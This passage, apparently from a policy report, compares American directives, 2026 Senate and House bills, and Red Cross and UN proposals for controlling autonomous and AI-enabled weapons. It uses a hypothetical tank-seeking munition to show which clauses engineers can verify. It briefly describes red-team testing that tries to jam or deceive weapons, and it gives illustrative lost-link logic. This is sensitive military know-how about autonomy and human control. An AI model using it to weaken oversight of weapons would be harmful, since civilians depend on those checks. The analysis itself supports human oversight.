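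The supplier and the military each have only part of the information needed to judge a model's reliability. The supplier knows how it trained the model and where its own tests found faults, while the military knows the mission and can test with classified data. Lawful use also doesn't guarantee reliability, since an agent can carry out an officer's lawful instruction wrongly. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives, courts and civil society to help decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than leaving the decision to AI companies or the armed forces alone.

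A standard could require suppliers to disclose a model's known limits and require independent testers to check the model in its intended military role. An official who wants to exceed the supplier's limits would then need test results to justify it. The Pentagon should also own the test questions and correct answers, so that it can run the same tests on a replacement model from another company before staff rely on it.

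## Design requirements in American policy, draft law and treaty proposals

The main American rule on the design of AI-enabled weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use machine learning. Several bills introduced in June 2026 copy much of its wording.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a design

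Every weapon under the directive must go through verification, validation and realistic testing. The tests have to show that it works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the example munition, a trial against uncovered tanks on a range without jamming would not be enough, because a real enemy would cover its tanks with netting and jam the radio.

The weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Engineers can meet much of this requirement with fixed limits like those on the X-62A.

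Trained operators must be able to distinguish their own actions from the system's. The interface must show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

After the first operational tests, any change requires further testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. The department must also show that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, though fast reprogramming helps only if the required testing is also fast.

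The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Among other things, the officials check the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test evidence and the legal review.

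Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and fire only at equipment;
- weapons that affect equipment by non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming.

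Weapons exempt from the senior review still need testing. A Patriot battery in automatic mode probably qualifies under the exemption for defending bases, even though Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption makes sense because these weapons must respond quickly, but it doesn't mean they are low-risk.

The example munition would need the review because an operator can send it to attack any armoured vehicle inside an area drawn on a map. It would need the review even if crews nearly always marked individual targets, since a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous.

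A later version might need another review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining the munition to find tanks under netting changes at least one of these. The directive provides no way to measure whether the change is substantial, so programme staff and reviewers could reasonably disagree.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review.

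### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon can change its own directive without a vote in Congress. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, gave it 90 days to review and update the text, a deadline also reported by Just Security. The order was part of the president's wider push, reported by Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, for the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

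The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by 9 December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

A House subcommittee's text for the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposes a different timetable and a wider scope. It would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to revise the directive and related policies. The new rules would also have to cover software that recommends targets, plans operations or matches weapons to targets.

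In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". It would put systems such as Maven under the same policies as the munitions they help direct. The strike on the school in Minab is a good reason to do so, because a weapon that works perfectly can still hit the wrong target if the target record contains an error.

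The House Armed Services Committee text leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. It calls for "realistic and combat-effective requirements" for operator intervention but does not define them. It would allow temporary or conditional use of a system with extra safeguards, and would not require the Pentagon to suspend any current operation while it rewrites the rules.

### Three Senate bills compared

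Three bills introduced in the U.S. Senate in early June would write design requirements into law, so that a later defence secretary could not remove them without Congress. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. On 8 June, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

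| Subject | HALO Act | Kelly's bill | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials together | The Pentagon's operational test director, for weapons able to work unsupervised | One under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Limits on an attack | Targets, time and area | No specific limits | Time and area |
| Lost communications | No attack on targets an operator has not selected | A fail-safe that enables manual control, where appropriate | No separate rule |
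| Records of attacks | Target data, decision logic and operator actions | Target data, decision logic and operator actions | No specific rule |
| Deliberate attempts to fool the system | Pentagon test guidance must include them | Independent "red-team" test before certification | General testing against adaptive adversaries |
| After a change | New review if the difference is material | Retest after a significant software update or a change of environment | Test the change; approval lasts three years and extends to similar variants |
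| Public test standards | No deadline | Within 18 months of enactment | No deadline |

Kelly's bill gives the most power to an independent tester. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that can choose and attack targets unsupervised unless the test director certified it. Before certification, a red team playing the enemy would try to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon. This is better than a general promise of robustness because ordinary test images include hardly any deliberate attacks.

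The certification rule has no delayed start, but the test director would have up to 18 months to publish standards for reliability, robustness, security and the performance of people and machines together. A weapon could therefore reach certification before the standards exist, and the director would then have to use the department's existing reliability standards.

Many of Kelly's design rules apply only "when appropriate given system design". That phrase is useful for a missile that flies for eight seconds and leaves nobody time to intervene. But it also lets a contractor argue that its own design choices make supervision inappropriate.

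Kelly's fail-safe for manual control would be hard to apply to an uncrewed munition, because nobody can steer it by hand if an enemy has jammed the radio link. Schiff's bill avoids this problem by requiring a safe limit on what the weapon does alone. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but the 2023 edition left it out.

The HALO Act defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive's wording is "select and engage". Read literally, the bill's definition covers the example munition if its network can draw a box around a tank, even if a person chooses every target. Yet the bill also lists identifying potential targets as a function of semi-autonomous weapons.

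It also exempts from its design and review rules any system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. Such a system would still need testing, because the exemption does not cover the testing section. But nobody would have to keep the otherwise required records of its decisions, even if an officer relied on its output to order a strike.

Schiff's testing rules add one important requirement to those in the directive, that trials include realistic civilian presence and behaviour. A target recogniser would have to be tested on buses and farm vehicles as well as tanks. But the rules make it optional to test whether operators have time to reject a suggestion. The Patriot evidence supports making that test compulsory whenever a design relies on the operator to catch errors.

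The Coons-Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. It sorts weapons into Level 1, which pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2, which pose moderate to high risk. But its approval and test requirements do not differ by level, so a reconnaissance drone's jammer and a munition that seeks out vehicles could be assigned different levels and still follow the same process.

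The bill's exemptions are broader than the directive's. Operator-supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks and fire only at equipment would be exempt from its testing and approval requirements, even if they were not defending a particular base or vehicle. Other Pentagon test rules could still apply, but the bill would add no protection for these weapons, even though the Patriot accidents suggest some is needed.

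One exception, based on evidence rather than a particular use, would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that lacks continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than approved, supervised alternatives. The bill does not specify how much safer and more reliable the weapon must be. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

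### What the committee adopted, and the compromise bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the autonomous-weapon clauses largely followed the Coons-Reed text and added substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted these clauses into the bill's base text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, also reported that the bill included Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force.

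The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require human supervision, ways to intervene, fail-safes, records of target selection and a repository for incidents. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A Senate committee sent the bill to the chamber's calendar on 15 June.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate measures left important gaps in protecting civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

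On 8 December 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the House and Senate's compromise version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it. The bill matched the president's main defence request but left out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted (Carter, 2026, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*).

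The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers procurement, research and testing in its first two titles. These titles include a section, carried over from the House Armed Services Committee's version, on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Other sections cover deputy directors for the operational test office, an alternative test pathway for selected programmes and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

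Neither title has a section on human responsibility for autonomous weapons, certification by the test director, or incident reporting. Negotiators may still have kept those ideas elsewhere, because the House had put its order to revise Directive 3000.09 and its incident programme in Title XV, much later in the bill. None of the June clauses was law when the compromise appeared, so contractors could not yet treat them as binding.

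### Which clauses an engineer can verify

The June bills mix engineering requirements with instructions to commanders, often in the same sentence. Separating the two shows how much a design standard could enforce today.

| Clause | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only within a set area and time | Engineering checks available now | Position and time are measurable |
| After losing the link, attack only targets already selected | Engineering checks available now | Testers can cut the link and observe the result |
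| Record sensor data and operator actions | Engineering checks available now | Testers can compare the log with a filmed trial |
| Record "decision logic" | A new technical standard | A trained network has no readable rule to copy into a log |
| Meet the department's reliability standards | A new technical standard | There is no public limit on the rate of wrong targets |
| Distinguish military from civilian objects in cluttered areas | A new technical standard | Someone must choose the scenes and the acceptable error rate |
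| Extend approval to a "substantially similar" version | A new technical standard | Small changes to weights can change which vehicles a network selects |
| Exercise judgement and care | A commander's duty | A design can support judgement but can't guarantee it |
| Accept responsibility for an attack | A commander's duty | Responsibility belongs to a person |

Under the Coons-Reed bill's clause on similar versions, a developer could update a system many times under one approval. An approval would last three years, and a team that releases a new recogniser every week would produce about 156 versions in that time. If officials judged each version substantially similar to the last, none would need a new approval, although the bill would still require tests of the changes.

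Some of the missing standards may come from work under way. According to LawAI, which studies law and AI, the previous year's defence act required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A general framework would still need specific error limits and test scenes before the Pentagon could use it to decide whether the example munition may fly.

### Three clauses applied to the example munition

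Under a strict reading of the HALO Act, if an operator sends a munition to attack any armoured vehicle within a set area and an enemy then jams the radio, the munition may attack only a vehicle that the operator has already marked.

```
link_lost = seconds_since_last_message > 2
if link_lost and vehicle not in marked_by_operator:
    do not attack
```

The bill does not define "degraded" communications, so the two-second limit is invented. At 50 metres per second, the munition travels 100 metres before the link counts as lost. Testers can cut the link while the munition is searching, just after the operator marks a vehicle, and during the dive, then check what happens each time.

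The code is simple, but identifying the marked vehicle may not be. If a tank drives behind some trees and a lorry comes out, the munition's tracker has to determine whether they are the same vehicle. The tracker may be a learned component, and testing the three lines of code would not reveal its mistakes.

The bill's wording also allows a looser reading, under which the rule would change very little. The bill bars attacks on "general classes" of targets that an operator has not "previously selected". A contractor could argue that the operator selected the class "armoured vehicles" before launch, so the munition may keep searching for targets in that class.

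If Congress meant only individually marked vehicles, an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack in the munition's autonomous mode, which commanders want partly because it can work through jamming. The lost-link rule would therefore make the munition less useful in combat, and Congress should decide openly whether to accept that instead of leaving the decision to a contractor's reading of one phrase.

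**Records of decision logic.** Schiff's and Kelly's bills both require records detailed enough for someone to review an attack afterwards. A munition that destroys its memory on impact must transmit the record first.

Suppose a munition's camera produces ten greyscale pictures a second, each 640 by 480 pixels with one byte per pixel. The last 20 seconds contain 200 pictures, or about 61 megabytes. A radio link carrying one million bits a second would need more than eight minutes to send them. If the munition sends only a 64-by-64-pixel crop from each picture, the total falls to about 0.8 megabytes, which takes around seven seconds. However, a tight crop could leave out objects near the target, such as a bus beside a tank.

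Engineers can test whether the record arrives and matches what the camera saw. With full pictures and the exact weights, reviewers could also rerun the network and reproduce a score of 0.93, but they still would not know why a bus received that score. A standard has to settle whether reproducing the score counts as recording "decision logic". If it does not, a neural network may be unable to comply.

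Enemy jamming would prevent the munition from sending any record. A programme that allows attacks without a link must either send a second aircraft to observe them or accept that nobody can review some of them.

The HALO Act makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and gives that person "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The definition points to the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the fighting.

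Reviewing 100 attacks a day for five minutes each would take that officer more than eight hours. Approving a class of attacks would take less time, but the officer would know less about each vehicle. Engineers can make the munition wait for an approval code and put a clear picture on the officer's screen, but they can't verify that the officer studied it, and a certificate for the software should not imply that the officer did.

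### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports could supply some of the evidence that tests don't provide. Kelly's bill would create a central repository of these reports, modelled on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots and mechanics describe problems so that others can avoid them. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

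This would help fill a gap in the Patriot evidence, which includes little about crews who correctly held fire. Suppose a year's reports from the example munition contain 40 wrong proposals, of which operators rejected 36. Operators would appear to catch 90% of the errors that people notice. The reports can't include errors that nobody noticed, so the share of all errors that operators catch could be much lower.

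The House Armed Services Committee text has a stronger procedure for acting on reports. Officials would sort each incident or vulnerability by whether it needs a local, programme-wide or department-wide response. For department-wide problems, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any safeguards in the plan were in place before continuing to use the system. Service members and contractors who reported problems in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

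The text also calls for access to the system's logs, data and model information. Without them, a report that a munition selected a bus as its target would alert engineers to a problem but give them little help in fixing it. The House would require a yearly unclassified report, while Kelly's repository would lead to classified briefings. Publishing trends without locations or enemy tactics would let outsiders check whether the same fault keeps recurring.

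The HALO Act would put its repository under the test director, so the people who collect failures could turn them directly into new tests. It would also give more work to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut.

### The case for speed and the cuts to the test office

Supporters of faster fielding argue that caution can also lead to deaths. Their strongest example is defence against drones. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second and a sensor first detects it a kilometre away, the defenders have 20 seconds to stop it. If ten arrive together and one operator must approve each shot, the operator has an average of two seconds per drone. Requiring approval for every shot would let some of them through.

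The main American texts all allow for such defences. Directive 3000.09 exempts some of them from senior review, Kelly's bill protects interceptors that keep human supervision in their design, and the Coons-Reed bill exempts a broad group. The HALO Act makes an exception when there is too little time for individual approvals and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. An interception over a crowded city might not meet the second condition, because falling debris could kill or seriously injure people.

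Schiff's exception also seems to contain a drafting mistake. One branch covers systems used only against incoming munitions, while the other lists "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the text exempts the drones themselves. The example munition is a small uncrewed aircraft, so it fits that wording, but it would still fail the condition about foreseeable deaths because tanks have crews.

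The same desire for speed extends beyond air defence. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, while still complying with test rules. Thirty days might be enough to test a model that drafts supply orders, but the evidence on agents in command and control gives little reason to expect that it is enough for one that ranks targets.

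According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee wanted a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for training, doctrine and making different systems work together. Combining these jobs could prevent each service from repeating the same trials or mistakes. But a command that exists to field autonomous weapons would have an interest in approving them, so its own tests could not replace an independent check.

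The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The office had already lost most of its authorised civilian posts. But the Senate text would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy.

Suppose the test office has six teams that can each assess six weapons a year, or 36 in total. Cutting it to two teams would reduce the total to 12. If 30 programmes needed certification, 18 would have to wait, or the teams would have to spend much less time on each weapon. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants both speed and evidence faces this trade-off. A larger office could shorten the queue without lowering the standard, so supporters of rapid fielding have good reason to oppose the cut.

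### The Red Cross proposal

International proposals start with what a weapon may do in war rather than who approves it. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the law of war, recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It is concerned that the person who activates such a weapon does not choose, and may not know, the exact target or the time and place of the attack.

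The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and use to situations where civilians are not present. It also proposes limits on duration, area and number of attacks, along with effective supervision and a way to intervene in time.

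Whether the example munition is "unpredictable" depends on what its users have to predict. With fixed weights, the network gives the same picture the same score every time. Testers may know that it wrongly selects fewer than one in 100 civilian vehicles in daylight over farmland. But the operator who draws a box on a map can't predict which vehicle the munition will attack, and nobody can fully explain why the network selected that vehicle.

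If the prohibition required an explanation of every score, it could exclude almost any weapon that uses a neural network to choose targets. If it required only a tested error rate under stated conditions, the munition might pass in empty farmland and fail beside a road full of refugees. The second interpretation is easier to turn into a design standard, but states would have to agree on an error rate and on what evidence is adequate. A munition that kept changing its weights after launch would probably fail under either interpretation, because its earlier test results would no longer describe it.

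The ICRC's limits on targets, time and area are closer to existing engineering practice. They resemble clauses in Directive 3000.09 and the HALO Act. Engineers can enforce the limits on time and area with a clock, a position sensor and a fallback. The condition that no civilians be present is much harder to enforce, because a camera can miss people inside buildings or under trees.

### The UN talks and the states that oppose a ban

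Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group has worked on a text setting out possible elements of an agreement, called the "rolling text" because the group's chair revises it as talks continue. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others support.

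The drafts governments were negotiating in 2025 would bar states from using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. States would keep "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over other autonomous weapons, including through limits on targets, duration and area. The group's mandate ran up to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and these drafts predate any decisions made there.

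"Context-appropriate", like the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", is open to interpretation. It can reasonably mean a quick veto for a missile defence battery and a careful check for a munition over a town. Two countries could apply it to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions. An engineer would need a table of the information and decision time required in each context before using the phrase as a test.

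The United States and Russia have resisted a treaty banning autonomous weapons and argued that the existing law of war applies. American officials have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian harm. If so, a ban could prevent forces from replacing an artillery barrage with a munition that destroys one tank and spares the houses around it.

That possibility should be taken seriously, but it depends on the munition and where forces use it. The recogniser experiments show that a system that is accurate on familiar pictures can become much less accurate when the location or viewing angle changes. A state that opposes a ban on the grounds that its weapons will be more precise should be able to support that claim with independent tests in realistic conditions, including trials with civilians nearby.

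Governments can examine such evidence in the legal reviews that existing law and policy require. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers conduct a preliminary review before development and another before fielding.

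A lawyer reviewing the example munition would need to know its average accuracy and also where and in what light testers flew it, which civilian vehicles it mistook for targets, and how long an operator has to stop an attack. The lawyer could then approve it for open farmland in daylight but not for towns.

Retraining a munition's recognition network raises the legal question again, because the new version may make different mistakes. The Coons-Reed bill would let an under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review, even for longer than a year, if forces needed the weapon in a real conflict or there was a compelling national interest. A waiver could get a useful correction to the front quickly, but it could also leave lawyers relying on test results from the old network.
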